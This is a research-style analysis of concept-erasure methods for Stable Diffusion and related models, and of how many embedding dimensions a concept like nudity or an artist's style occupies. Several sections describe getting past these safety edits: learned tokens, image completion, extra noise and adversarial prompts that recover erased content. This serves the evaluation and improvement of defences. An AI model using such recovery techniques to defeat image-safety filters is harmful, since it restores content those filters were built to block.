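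Chen and colleagues assume centred embeddings in their derivation, but centring would reduce the concept's term to the variation in α_i, the strength of the style in prompt i. Their algorithm doesn't centre the embeddings, so its first component should be close to the mean embedding. Running the same SVD on prompts that name no artist would show how much less dominant the first component is without the style.

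Another of their experiments suggests that the first component includes shared content. They replaced each embedding e with e + λu(u·e), where u is the first component for Van Gogh's style. As they increased λ, prompts for a sunflower and a village that specified no style gradually produced images in Van Gogh's style. If u contained only his style, u·e should be close to zero for a neutral prompt, and a moderate λ would change very little. In the four-entry example, u·e is about 7.2 for a neutral prompt when u is the first direction of the uncentred concept prompts, and exactly 0 when u is the pure concept direction. Another possible explanation is that CLIP associates sunflowers and villages with Van Gogh, since he painted both.

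If the first component includes shared content, projecting it out also changes neutral prompts. In the example, the neutral prompt (8, 0, 2, 0) becomes (1.6, −3.2, 2, 0) and loses 75% of its squared length.

### One direction per painting

Chen and colleagues argued for rank one but decided that one direction was not enough to erase an artist's style, partly because two earlier methods, MACE and SPM, had blocked Van Gogh's name but not the titles of his paintings. Both methods failed on "Starry Night" and to some extent even on "Vincent Gogh". These failures are weak evidence about dimension, because both methods train small additions to the model's weights rather than projecting a single direction out of the text embedding.

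A comparison of three versions of SAFER, on Monet's style, is more relevant.

- The first version finds one direction from prompts that contain "Claude Monet". It removed the style when a prompt contained that name, but not when a prompt alluded to his painting *Impression, Sunrise* or to his water lilies.
- The second version replaces the name with a token from textual inversion, a technique that learns a new token embedding from example images until the model can depict their content. With one of the *Water Lilies* paintings as the example, this version removed the style from a prompt that mentioned both water lilies and Monet. Traces remained for *Impression, Sunrise*.
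- The third version adds directions from several more paintings, and Chen and colleagues saw no traces of the style in its images.

The second version improved erasure over the first without adding a dimension, so the original direction was partly wrong. Only the third version provides evidence about the number of directions. A fairer test would compare the third version with a single direction fitted to all the same paintings, since a direction learned only from *Water Lilies* may be a poor choice for *Impression, Sunrise*. The comparison also consists of example images without scores.

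SAFER's method of adding directions makes them hard to count. It uses only new paintings whose similarity to the initial one, as measured by an image-recognition network, is above a threshold. For each of these, it runs textual inversion, puts the learned token into a set of prompts and keeps only the first component. Chen and colleagues added directions because Van Gogh painted in several styles, but the threshold would exclude the paintings least like the initial one.

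SAFER then multiplies the projections together, as (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)(I − u₂u₂ᵀ). This removes the whole plane containing u₁ and u₂ only if the two directions are perpendicular. For example, if u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), projecting out u₂ from the vector (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6). Projecting out u₁ from that gives (0, −0.6), which still has a component along u₂, whereas projecting out the plane would leave nothing. The product can leave up to cos θ of the length of a vector in the plane, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Directions from two similar paintings by the same artist are probably close together, and with a cosine of 0.9 the product can leave 90% of the length. Ten paintings could therefore remove much less than ten dimensions. Haas and colleagues use a general formula that corrects for overlap, which would avoid this problem.

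Chen and colleagues scored the full method by matching each generated image with the most similar real painting in a reference set and averaging the similarities. The average should be low for the erased artist and high for the other artists.

| Erased style | Erased artist, before | After | Other artists, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Picasso | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
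| Monet | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Five other erasure methods left higher scores for the erased artist in all three cases, ranging from 0.33 to 0.60 for Van Gogh. But removing Van Gogh's style degraded the other artists' styles much more than removing Monet's did. It is hard to say whether 0.30 means that some of Van Gogh's style is left, because two unrelated paintings would also have some similarity.

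The object tests measured how often CLIP recognised the erased class in generated images. With airplanes erased, its accuracy fell from 96% to 7% for prompts that said "airplane", and from 95% to 8% for "jet", "aircraft" and "plane". Averaged over ten classes, accuracy on synonyms fell from 84% to 8%, while accuracy on the nine classes that were not erased fell from 99% to 91%. Erasing cats reduced accuracy on the other classes to 86%. On a standard set of prompts, SAFER also reduced detections of nudity from 376 to 22, while MACE reduced them to 29.

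These scores show that projection can erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 even when the prompt uses a synonym. Chen and colleagues don't state how many directions they used for each result, so we can't tell from the scores whether the second or third direction made a difference.

### Subspaces from phrase lists and weighted spectra

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) skips the SVD. The user lists K phrases for the unwanted concept, and their embeddings become the columns of a matrix C. The method projects with the same overlap-corrected formula as Haas and colleagues, which treats every direction in the span of C equally. This span has K dimensions, or fewer if one phrase's embedding is a linear combination of the others. Adding near-synonyms therefore raises the dimension even if they contribute almost nothing new.

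SAFREE limits the damage to harmless content by changing only some of the tokens. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the rest and measures how far the average lies from the span of C. If leaving out a token increases that distance noticeably, SAFREE removes the component of that token's embedding that lies in the span. It then projects the result onto the span of these averages to keep it close to the model's usual inputs. This last step can restore part of the unwanted component, because the two projections may not commute.

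Yoon and colleagues also tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer. On four sets of adversarial prompts, it reduced the rate of nudity in the model's outputs from 53–72% to 17–43%. A short list of phrases therefore captures much of the concept in a newer architecture too, but the list fixes the dimension in advance. Some of the effect also comes from finding the right tokens. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, replacing the flagged tokens with an empty embedding also greatly reduced unsafe images, though it lowered image quality. *InGuard* (2026) still uses this kind of projection and selects the subspace based on the predicted risk category.

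*CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) avoids having to choose k. The method computes one SVD for the token embeddings of concepts to forget and another for concepts to retain. An ordinary projection UUᵀ would weight all the directions equally, so the method starts from UΣ²Uᵀ, which weights each direction by its squared singular value. In the example with four pairs, those squares are 36 and 4, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. An eraser with these weights would remove 90% of a vector's component along the first direction and 10% along the second. Das Biswas and colleagues found this scheme too rigid and added an adjustable function that changes how strongly the weights depend on the singular values.

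With these weights, the erased subspace has no clear dimension, because every direction belongs to it to some degree. The weighting also assumes that directions with large singular values are the most important to the concept. When every prompt names the concept, the largest may instead reflect other content the prompts share. The edit partly corrects for this by protecting directions that the concept prompts share with the retain set, which therefore plays a similar role to the neutral prompts in contrastive pairs.

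### An estimate of eleven

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) refers to an "estimated intrinsic dimensionality" of about 11 for unsafe content in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The number comes from tuning a safety filter, which compares a new prompt's embedding with those of the K nearest harmful and K nearest benign prompts in a labelled set. If the filter classifies the prompt as unsafe, it generates an image and blurs the regions that most resemble the harmful neighbours. Zhang and colleagues tried different values of K on a set of adversarial prompts, and the filter removed the most nudity with K near 11. They call this peak consistent with the intrinsic dimension, but they describe their choice of K = 11 as empirical and give no separate method of estimating the dimension.

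The best K depends on how densely the stored prompts cover the space. If we stored every prompt twice, a filter would need about 22 neighbours instead of 11 to use the same information about the same concept. The 11 neighbours also don't have to span 11 dimensions, since they could all lie along a line. For one explicit prompt, the 11 nearest stored concepts had cosine similarities ranging from 0.59 down to about 0.2, and those beyond the 20th had similarities between 0.07 and 0.17. The peak may therefore just mark where the stored prompts stop being relevant.

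The filter also compares prompts outside CLIP's text embedding space, after passing CLIP's output through a small network trained to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. This network can change the dimension. When the filter looks for regions to blur, it combines the 11 neighbours into a weighted average, so that step uses a single vector. To actually estimate intrinsic dimension, one could count how many points lie within a distance r of a typical point. That count grows roughly in proportion to r on a curve, r² on a surface and r¹¹ in an 11-dimensional set.

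### From text embeddings to activations

The text embedding may also be the wrong place to measure a concept's dimensions. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) compares it with cross-attention activations, the mixtures of token values that image locations receive. These activations depend on the prompt, the state of the image, the denoising step and the layer. For nine styles, fictional characters and celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Moon and colleagues used six short prompts naming each concept, such as "a photo of Pikachu". They ran SVD on both kinds of vectors and kept enough directions to reach 95% of the variance. They then trained linear classifiers on the projected vectors and tested them on more natural prompts for the same concepts.

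The classifiers recognised 12% of the new prompts from the text directions and 64% from the activation directions. Both sets of directions came from six vectors, so neither could have more than six dimensions. The difference therefore came mainly from measuring the concept in the activations rather than in the text. Using 600 activation vectors instead of six raised the result only to 66%, as we would expect if a concept filled few dimensions of the activations. But Moon and colleagues describe no centring step, so their 95% may consist largely of the mean, and adding vectors would then add few directions.

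An earlier version of the paper, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, reports that edits based on prompts that name a concept consistently fail to block paraphrases that evoke it without naming it. This repeats the "Starry Night" problem and suggests that the weakness comes partly from the prompts used for the edits.

Moon and colleagues also saw signs that the leading directions contain content shared across characters. When they erased Pikachu without listing any characters to keep, Pikachu almost disappeared, but so did many of the other characters. This happened with both text and activation directions. They concluded that the edit had removed "a broad semantic direction". After restoring the list of characters to keep, they increased the number of natural prompts about Pikachu from six to 50. With text directions, the additional prompts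 strengthened the erasure but did more damage to other characters. With activation directions, erasure was already strong with a few prompts, and adding more reduced the damage.

The activation directions also depend on the denoising steps. When Moon and colleagues collected activations from a one-step run, the edited model still produced the target in 74% of images, compared with 14% when they used ten steps. The directions from one step evidently do not cover those from other steps, so an SVD of activations from a single step could miss some of the concept's dimensions.

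Moon and colleagues also varied the threshold on two newer models, SDXL, a larger U-Net model, and FLUX.1-dev, with fictional characters as the targets and no retain set. On SDXL, raising the threshold for the activation directions removed progressively more of the target. On FLUX.1-dev, the activation directions kept the target well below its original rate. The text directions had little effect on either model over much of the threshold range, so even the results for text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not carry over. The paper doesn't report how many directions each threshold keeps. The trend on SDXL suggests that the later directions carry part of the concept. General damage to the images probably doesn't fully explain the trend, since the other characters survived comparatively well.

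## What survives when one direction is removed?

A direct way to test what a model can still draw is to remove one direction and look for inputs that bring the concept back. Singular values are less direct evidence because they only describe how prompt embeddings are spread out. Researchers often search for these inputs with textual inversion, which fits a new token to the edited model. The recovery rate is the proportion of images generated from that token in which a classifier finds the concept.

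A learned token might carry information that the model lacks, in which case recovering a concept with that token would not be evidence about the model. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) compares concepts well represented in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data with concepts probably absent from it. Textual inversion worked much worse for the second group, so a high recovery rate suggests that the edited model still contains information about the concept.

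Residual content has at least three possible explanations:

- The concept fills further dimensions, and the edit removed only some of them.
- One direction would have been enough, but the edit removed a badly chosen one, as INLP did in the earlier example with correlated coordinates.
- The edit blocked the route from certain words to the model's knowledge of the concept and left the knowledge intact.

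When erasing Van Gogh's name failed to stop "Starry Night" from producing his style, any of these could have been the reason.

### Erasing one token, then three

In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) looked for content that remained after they erased single tokens for five concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased the tokens with Concept Ablation, which fine-tunes a model until its noise predictions for a specific prompt, such as "grumpy cat", match those for a more general one, such as "cat".

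Textual inversion adjusts a token in small steps. Nguyen and colleagues kept many versions of the token from the later part of one run, all of which produced the concept. When they erased one randomly chosen version, the others stopped producing the concept too. The erased version's cosine similarity to the others ranged from 0.6 to 1. The researchers then fitted a new token to the edited model, and the concept came back. The new token's cosine similarity to the earlier versions was only 0.3 to 0.4.

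They concluded that a concept might be a subspace, and that erasing it would also erase any token whose cosine similarity with the subspace exceeds 0.6. To test this, they needed several distinct tokens, which they collected with a loop from *STEREO*, an earlier erasure method. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) had designed the loop because erasing synonyms was not enough. A model trained to erase "church" and its synonyms still produced churches from a learned token.

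STEREO alternates between erasing the concept and fitting a token that restores it, adding each new token to the list of things to erase. These repeated edits badly damage the model's other images, so STEREO uses the loop only to collect tokens. It then returns to the original model and erases all of them in one round of fine-tuning, while training the model to preserve some harmless "anchor" concepts.

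Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely later tokens matched their projections onto the span of the first few. The average cosine similarity passed 0.6 once the span included three tokens. When they then used STEREO's final stage to erase tokens, the average recovery rate was 85.32% after erasing two and 3.21% after erasing three.

A cosine similarity of 0.6 with the span of the three tokens is large, since a random vector in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about √(3/768) ≈ 0.06 with a three-dimensional subspace. But a token at the 0.6 threshold still has 64% of its squared length outside the span (1 − 0.6² = 0.64), so projecting out the span would leave 80% of its length. Fine-tuning on three tokens evidently disabled inputs that lie mostly outside their span, so the result doesn't establish that the concept fits into three dimensions.

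Textual inversion needs only one remaining way to produce the concept, so recovery can stay high until an edit removes the last one. This could explain the sudden drop between two tokens and three.

### What a count of tokens measures

Three tokens were enough on average across five concepts, but the number of text inputs need not equal the dimension of the visual content. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) describes 50 embeddings learned for Van Gogh's style. Their cosine similarities with the embedding of his name cluster around 0, even though the name is meant to evoke the same style. This is possible because the text encoder can turn very different inputs into similar outputs.

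Tokens that look different can also work through one shared direction. Suppose a model draws a concept whenever a vector extends far enough along a direction w, and each learned token has a cosine similarity of 0.59 with w but is otherwise random. Any two tokens then have a cosine similarity of about 0.59² ≈ 0.35, within the range Nguyen and colleagues found. Three such tokens span three dimensions, but projecting out w alone would disable all of them.

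In the supplement to *SuMa*, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the single token closest to all three collected tokens, measured by total squared distance between their cross-attention keys and values. That token is the average of the three. Erasing one of the three had left the others working. Erasing the average with Concept Ablation disabled all three, but it did not protect the model against newly fitted tokens.

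If the tokens shared only w, their average would have a cosine similarity of about 0.79 with w. By symmetry, w would have the same similarity with the tokens' three-dimensional span, so projecting out the average would remove as much of w as projecting out all three tokens. In the experiments, erasing three tokens blocked recovery and erasing their average did not, which favours further dimensions over a single shared direction. However, Nguyen and colleagues erased the average with Concept Ablation and the three tokens with STEREO's final stage, so the change of method could have contributed to the difference.

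The similarities may also be inflated. In SuMa's main experiments, every token starts from the embedding of the same ordinary word, and any part of that embedding that survives training makes the tokens more alike. If the five-concept experiment also started this way, random vectors are too lenient a baseline. A better baseline would be tokens fitted to unrelated concepts from the same starting word.

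Successive editing complicates the count further, because a token fitted to an edited model adapts to the edit as well as to the concept. To see what the tokens had captured, Nguyen and colleagues put those from five rounds of editing back into the original model. Tokens from the first four rounds still carried much of the concept. By the fifth, the celebrities' likenesses had mostly gone, as had much of Van Gogh's style. Some other concepts were still recognisable, but their features had already appeared with earlier tokens. There therefore seem to be few distinct inputs, at least as judged by eye.

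### The same three tokens, erased in two ways

SuMa's own erasure method retrains the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. In each layer, a subspace loss moves the outputs for the three target tokens into the span of three reference tokens. These come from an early stage of textual inversion and depict something more general, such as a cat instead of Grumpy Cat. The full method adds Concept Ablation's loss, which acts on the predicted noise.

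The supplement gives recovery rates for the subspace loss alone and for the full method:

| Concepts | Subspace loss alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| A dog breed, garbage trucks and golf balls | 29–37% | 3–18% |
| Two fictional characters and Grumpy Cat | 38–47% | 14–19% |
| Three celebrities | 57–73% | 5–12% |
| Van Gogh's style | 76% | 5% |

The unedited model's average rates were between 84% and 97%, so the subspace loss alone helped noticeably with objects but much less with celebrities and Van Gogh's style. Both versions target the same kind of three-token subspace, so the number of directions can't explain the difference between the columns. Moving the keys and values into a harmless subspace evidently did not stop the network from producing a face or a style by other means.

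After training with the subspace loss alone, newly fitted tokens for celebrities produced the person in the edited model but not in the original one. Nguyen and colleagues saw this only for celebrities. These tokens use a route that the edit created or changed, so we can't count them as dimensions of the person's likeness in the original model.

The full SuMa method also damaged other images less than STEREO did. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on celebrities, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) was 17.9 for SuMa, 26.3 for STEREO and 17.0 for the unedited model. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference set, and a lower score means a closer match. STEREO blocked recovery slightly better, with a recovery rate of 2% against SuMa's 9%. Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were similar, but it has the same architecture as 1.4.

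### Projecting out more directions

Projection removes only the directions it is given, whereas fine-tuning can also affect inputs outside the chosen subspace. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) tests two projection methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. AdaVD removes one direction from the cross-attention value at each token position, while PARSE, the paper's own method, removes a larger subspace.

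PARSE first searches the text encoder's vocabulary for words that steer denoising in a similar way to the target. It removes the directions of those words, then fits learned tokens to the edited model and adds up to five more directions. Saha and colleagues report these recovery rates:

| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85% | 66% | 97% |
| AdaVD | 86% | 75% | 95% |
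| PARSE without the vocabulary search | 64% | 40% | 58% |
| PARSE without learned tokens | 24% | 10% | 13% |
| Full PARSE | 3% | 6% | 9% |

AdaVD removes one direction per token position. On ordinary prompts, this reduced nudity from 65% of images to 2%, and garbage trucks from 96% to none. But learned tokens still produced the concepts about as often as they did in the unedited model, so the removal blocked little more than the concepts' names.

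Most of PARSE's improvement came from the vocabulary search. This is consistent with the concept occupying more than one dimension, but a larger subspace is also more likely to contain the concept's direction if there is only one. Separating these explanations would require comparing PARSE with a single direction fitted to the same words and learned tokens.

It is also hard to tell how many dimensions PARSE removes. To protect harmless content, it first subtracts from the directions it will erase anything in the span of the about 40,000 words it retains. The values of that many words almost certainly span all the available dimensions, since text embeddings with 768 entries allow at most 768 dimensions at any layer. Protecting that whole span would leave nothing to erase, so in practice PARSE must protect a smaller subspace than its formula implies. Saha and colleagues caution that successful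 projection does not imply that concepts are globally linear.

Recovery rates also vary between laboratories. When STEREO is used to erase Van Gogh's style from the same base model, Saha and colleagues report a recovery rate of 17%, while Nguyen and colleagues report 0%. The two groups used different classifiers, and Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented STEREO themselves. A difference of a few points between methods from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

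### One learned vector against seventeen phrases

A learned vector can also help suppress a concept. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) started from DUO, which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pairs of unsafe and safe images. Its β setting controls how closely the edited model stays to the original, and lower values allow larger changes. They then added SAFREE, which removes the span of a list of phrases from parts of the prompt.

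On 95 adversarial prompts for nudity, DUO alone at β = 500 had a defence success rate of 0.93, meaning that a detector found no nudity in 93% of its images. Adding SAFREE with 17 phrases lowered the rate to 0.84. Replacing the phrases with one embedding learned from the edited model raised it to 0.97.

Going from up to 17 dimensions to one thus improved the defence. A badly chosen subspace could explain this, but missing dimensions can't easily do so. Shin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning had made the model unresponsive to explicit phrases, so the embeddings of those phrases no longer corresponded to the images it generated. The learned embedding also suppressed nudity in versions of DUO with other values of β and still produced nudity in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so unlike the celebrity tokens, it was not specific to one edited model.

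Some of the improvement came from changing the images more. At β = 500, similarity to the original model's images fell from 0.65 with the phrases to 0.56 with the learned embedding. DUO with the phrases reached a success rate of 0.94 and a similarity of 0.55 at β = 250, so at roughly equal similarity the learned embedding's lead is only three images out of 95. The evidence for the learned embedding is stronger at β = 2000, where it raised the success rate from 0.57 to 0.95 while similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.63.

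These results do not show that nudity occupies a single direction, because Shin and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts and did not search for new inputs that might work after the learned embedding had been removed. ESD, SAFREE and similar methods can all pass a test with fixed prompts even when a fitted token would still make the model generate nudity.

### Knowledge that needs no new word

Textual inversion searches only for text inputs, but a model may also produce an erased concept when given part of the image, even if no single token is enough. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of erasure. Avoidance redirects the model's guidance away from a concept and can leave what the model learned about it intact, while destruction makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the guidance.

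They applied seven erasure methods to ten objects and three styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides fitting tokens, they let the original model carry out the first fifth of the denoising steps and had the edited model finish the picture. They also added extra noise during generation, so that the model would explore more possible images. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased concept, with accuracy on unrelated concepts in the last column:

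| Method | Concept named | Learned token | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

UCE and ESD-x change only the cross-attention layers. Models edited with either method often completed a concept that they would not draw from its name. The unedited model completed it in 78% of cases. We would expect the edited models to behave this way if the edits had blocked the route from the text but left the other image layers able to draw the concept.

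STEREO is the more surprising case, because a learned token recovered only 6.3%, while having the edited model finish a picture the original model had started recovered 21.2%. Some of the concept may already have been visible when the edited model took over, since STEREO's figure was only 3.2% when the original model had carried out just a tenth of the steps. But the partial picture can't be the whole explanation, because the model edited by gradient ascent, which directly trains it to make the concept less likely, scored only 3.2% from the later starting point. That model was also poor at drawing unrelated concepts, so its low score partly reflects general damage.

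Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the erased concept. As gradient ascent became stronger, its images converged on a consistent replacement, while those from ESD became more varied. They associate a consistent replacement with destruction, because guidance towards the concept still works but leads to the closest remaining concept. They acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent replacements, and that some methods don't fit clearly into either category. In one example, extra noise recovered a church after learned tokens and adversarial prompts had failed to do so.

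### Telling the explanations apart

If a concept occupies more than one dimension, removing several directions should erase it when removing the best single direction does not, even if both edits use the same method and draw on the same contexts and learned tokens. One could then take a token that restores the concept in the edited model, subtract its component inside the removed subspace, and give the remainder to the original model. If the remainder still produces the concept, the removed subspace did not contain all of it. Rescaling the remainder to the original token's length would keep it from failing only because its signal is weaker.

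If the first direction was badly chosen, a single direction refitted to more contexts should work about as well as a subspace, even on contexts not used in the fitting. Learned tokens that restore the concept should also all have a sizeable component along the refitted direction, even if they are otherwise dissimilar. SuMa's average token is the closest to such a test, and it failed, but the average of three tokens isn't necessarily the best single direction.

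If the edit only blocked the route from text to the concept, the concept should return in tests that don't depend on finding a new text input, such as completing a partial image. Removing more text directions should then reduce recovery by learned tokens but have little effect on those tests. An edit to the image layers that leaves the text directions alone should do the opposite. Lu and colleagues' results for UCE and ESD-x are consistent with a blocked route, but their study did not vary the number of directions removed, so it can't rule out that the text side of the concept also has further dimensions.

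## Is nudity one concept or several?

If a model still produces nudity after an edit removes one direction, the reason may be that "nudity" covers several kinds of picture. A marble statue, a beach photograph and an anatomical drawing can all show nudity and have little else in common. An edit based on one kind might not remove the others.

In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) generalize this into a claim about "broad" and "narrow" concepts. A narrow concept, such as Pikachu or Elon Musk, is specific and concrete, and a name or short description represents it well. A broad concept, such as violence or sexual content, takes many visual forms. Cai and colleagues argue that erasure methods struggle with broad concepts because the methods use a single signal for all of these forms. In their examples of violence, the existing methods SAFREE and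 TRCE mainly suppressed bloodshed and did not fully remove gunfights and riots.

How broad a concept is depends partly on its label. "Sexual content" covers more than "nudity", just as "animal" covers more than "cat", but choosing the broader label does not change the model. Any claim that nudity is one concept or several therefore needs evidence about how the model represents it.

### Sixteen prototypes

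Cai and colleagues look for the different forms of a harmful concept in five steps.

1. They use templates to produce 400 contrastive prompt pairs.
2. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates four images from each prompt, with the same random seeds for both prompts in a pair.
3. CLIP's image encoder turns the images into vectors. Within each pair of prompts, they subtract every vector without the concept from every vector with it. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 differences per pair, or 6,400 in total.
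4. K-means clustering sorts the differences into K groups. It assigns each difference to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. The final centres are the "prototypes".
5. Stable Diffusion takes text embeddings as input, not CLIP image vectors. For each prototype, they therefore train a short sequence of token embeddings until CLIP's text encoder maps it to a vector pointing as nearly as possible in the prototype's direction.

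When a user enters a prompt, the method finds the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to it. If the similarity is above a threshold, the sampler steers away from that prototype by subtracting this term from the usual classifier-free guidance:

β · [ε_θ(x_t, t, e_k) − ε_θ(x_t, t, e_∅)]

Here e_k is the learned text for the nearest prototype, and β sets the steering strength. If no prototype passes the threshold, the sampler generates the image as usual.

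Cai and colleagues use 16 prototypes for each harmful concept, two for each fictional character and one for each artist's style. When there is only one prototype (K = 1), it is the average of all the differences, which is the usual way to find a single concept direction.

They tested the method on I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that are likely to produce inappropriate images. I2P has seven categories, and they pooled the prototypes for all seven. The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier called Q16 flagged as inappropriate, for four of the categories and overall:

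| Method | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Shocking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 54.5 | 40.1 | 35.5 | 42.1 | 35.6 |
| SLD | 22.9 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.0 | 35.6 |
| ESD | 16.4 | 6.3 | 11.1 | 16.1 | 12.2 |
| RECE | 8.6 | 14.2 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| SAFREE | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 8.8 |
| AdaVD | 2.7 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| TRCE | 1.7 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Prototypes | 1.7 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 5.2 |

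(The overall figure for SLD, which redirects the guidance during sampling, is probably a mistake. It equals the unedited model's, although SLD scored below 23% in six of the seven categories.)

The prototype method has the best overall result, but its advantage for sexual content is small. Both it and TRCE, which fine-tunes the model, reach 1.7%, while AdaVD, which removes one direction per token position, reaches 2.7%. AdaVD trails the prototype method by about seven percentage points on each of violence, self-harm and shocking content. We would expect this pattern if those categories were broader than sexual content, although the two methods differ in more than the number of directions they use.

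The method also works on newer models. On three sets of adversarial prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer, it reduced the success rate from 60–72% to 8–31%, while SAFREE reduced it to 27–43%. On SDXL, the method reduced the rate from 34–71% to 13–24%. These tests did not vary the number of prototypes, so they don't show whether the newer models need as many.

### Do sixteen clusters fill sixteen dimensions?

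Cai and colleagues varied the number of prototypes, K, for sexual content, doubling it from 1 up to 128. They measured how often NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, found nudity, and used CLIP to score how well the images matched their prompts. As K rose from 1 to 16, the images gradually contained less nudity but also matched their prompts less closely. Erasure became substantially more effective at K = 16. With 32 or more prototypes, CLIP scores recovered much of their earlier drop, while suppression of nudity remained competitive. Shocking content followed a similar pattern.

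They recommend about 16 prototypes, arguing that larger sets bring diminishing returns and may add noise. But noise does not easily explain why the images matched their prompts better at K = 32 than at K = 16. Image quality also reached a low point at K = 16, whereas we would expect it to level off near there if the concept had 16 modes.

The threshold, rather than multiple modes, could explain the first half of the sweep. The sampler steers each image away from at most one prototype, however many there are. When K = 1, that prototype averages over every kind of picture and may not resemble any particular prompt closely enough to pass the threshold, so the method would do nothing. With more prototypes, more prompts would probably pass, which would reduce nudity and also disturb more images. Running K = 1 without a threshold, with β adjusted to match image quality, would show how much of the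 improvement comes from the additional prototypes.

K-means also returns as many clusters as the user requests, so with K set to 16 it would divide even a single round cloud of points into 16 groups. The 16 prototypes may also span fewer than 16 dimensions, since 16 vectors spaced evenly around a circle all lie in one plane. An SVD of the prototypes would show how many dimensions they span. Both 16 and the estimate of 11 dimensions from tuning a safety filter are settings that worked well, not measurements of dimension, although the two numbers are fairly close.

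Some of the clusters may reflect content other than the concept. Only four of the 16 differences from each pair of prompts compare images with the same seed. The other 12 also include whatever changes between seeds, such as pose and composition. To interpret the prototypes, Cai and colleagues listed the words in CLIP's vocabulary closest to each one, and sorted the 16 prototypes for sexual content into five groups:

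- Four represent female nudity.
- Three represent lingerie and swimwear.
- Two represent male figures, such as wrestlers.
- Four represent artistic treatments, including sculpture and black-and-white photography.
- Three are miscellaneous. Cai and colleagues attribute one of these to bias in the training data and label another as noise.

Even if the clusters are real, nudity itself accounts for only some of them. The model often depicts nudity in the style of black-and-white photography, which also appears in many harmless pictures. Other harmful concepts have similar clusters. Five of the prototypes for illegal activity concern graffiti, and one prototype for violence is closest to words such as "bartender" and "waitress".

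The evidence that styles and characters are narrow is weaker still, because Cai and colleagues used one prototype for styles and two for characters without reporting results for other numbers. They erased the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso together and measured how much the images changed with LPIPS, a score of perceptual difference. Images in other styles changed by only 0.18, the least of any method, but images in the erased styles changed by 0.44, less than with four of the five other methods they tested (0.47 to 0.75). One prototype per style may therefore not have removed the styles fully, and a second might have helped.

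Even perfectly separate clusters of CLIP image embeddings would describe only finished pictures. Stable Diffusion does not use CLIP's image encoder to generate images, so distances between these embeddings need not match distances inside the denoiser. For example, adding "nude" to prompts about a statue and a beach could shift both text embeddings in the same direction and still produce very different pictures.

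### Features inside the denoiser

Sparse autoencoders, which Engels and colleagues used to find circular features in language models, provide a second line of evidence, because researchers can train them on the denoiser's own activations. With a dictionary of n vectors, a sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_n d_n

where b is a constant vector, the d's are the dictionary vectors, and no weight z is negative. Training minimises the reconstruction error while allowing only a few weights to differ from zero, often 32. Each dictionary vector with its weight is called a feature. Researchers don't usually tell the autoencoder which concepts to learn. They find out afterwards which features are active when a concept is present.

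*PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such features to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its autoencoder takes as input the output of a cross-attention block in the expanding half of the U-Net, a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,280 entries each. The dictionary also has 1,280 features.

To find the features for nudity, they used a language model to write 100 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that included nudity and one that didn't. They scored each feature separately on the two sets of prompts, multiplying its average activation by the proportion of denoising steps at which it was among the most active. A feature qualified if its score was above a high percentile for the prompts with nudity but not for those without, which excludes features that respond to people or photographs in general. When they compared selection rules, each rule picked seven features.

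Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the cross-attention weights to push the selected features towards zero and keep the others unchanged. On I2P, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 582 to 6. Fine-tuning against seven random features left 619 detections, which suggests that the choice of features was responsible for most of the effect on ordinary prompts. On one set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, fine-tuning against the random features reduced the number of successful attacks from 965 to 470, and fine-tuning against the selected features reduced it to 8. Part of the resistance to such prompts therefore seems to come from fine-tuning itself, regardless of which features it targets.

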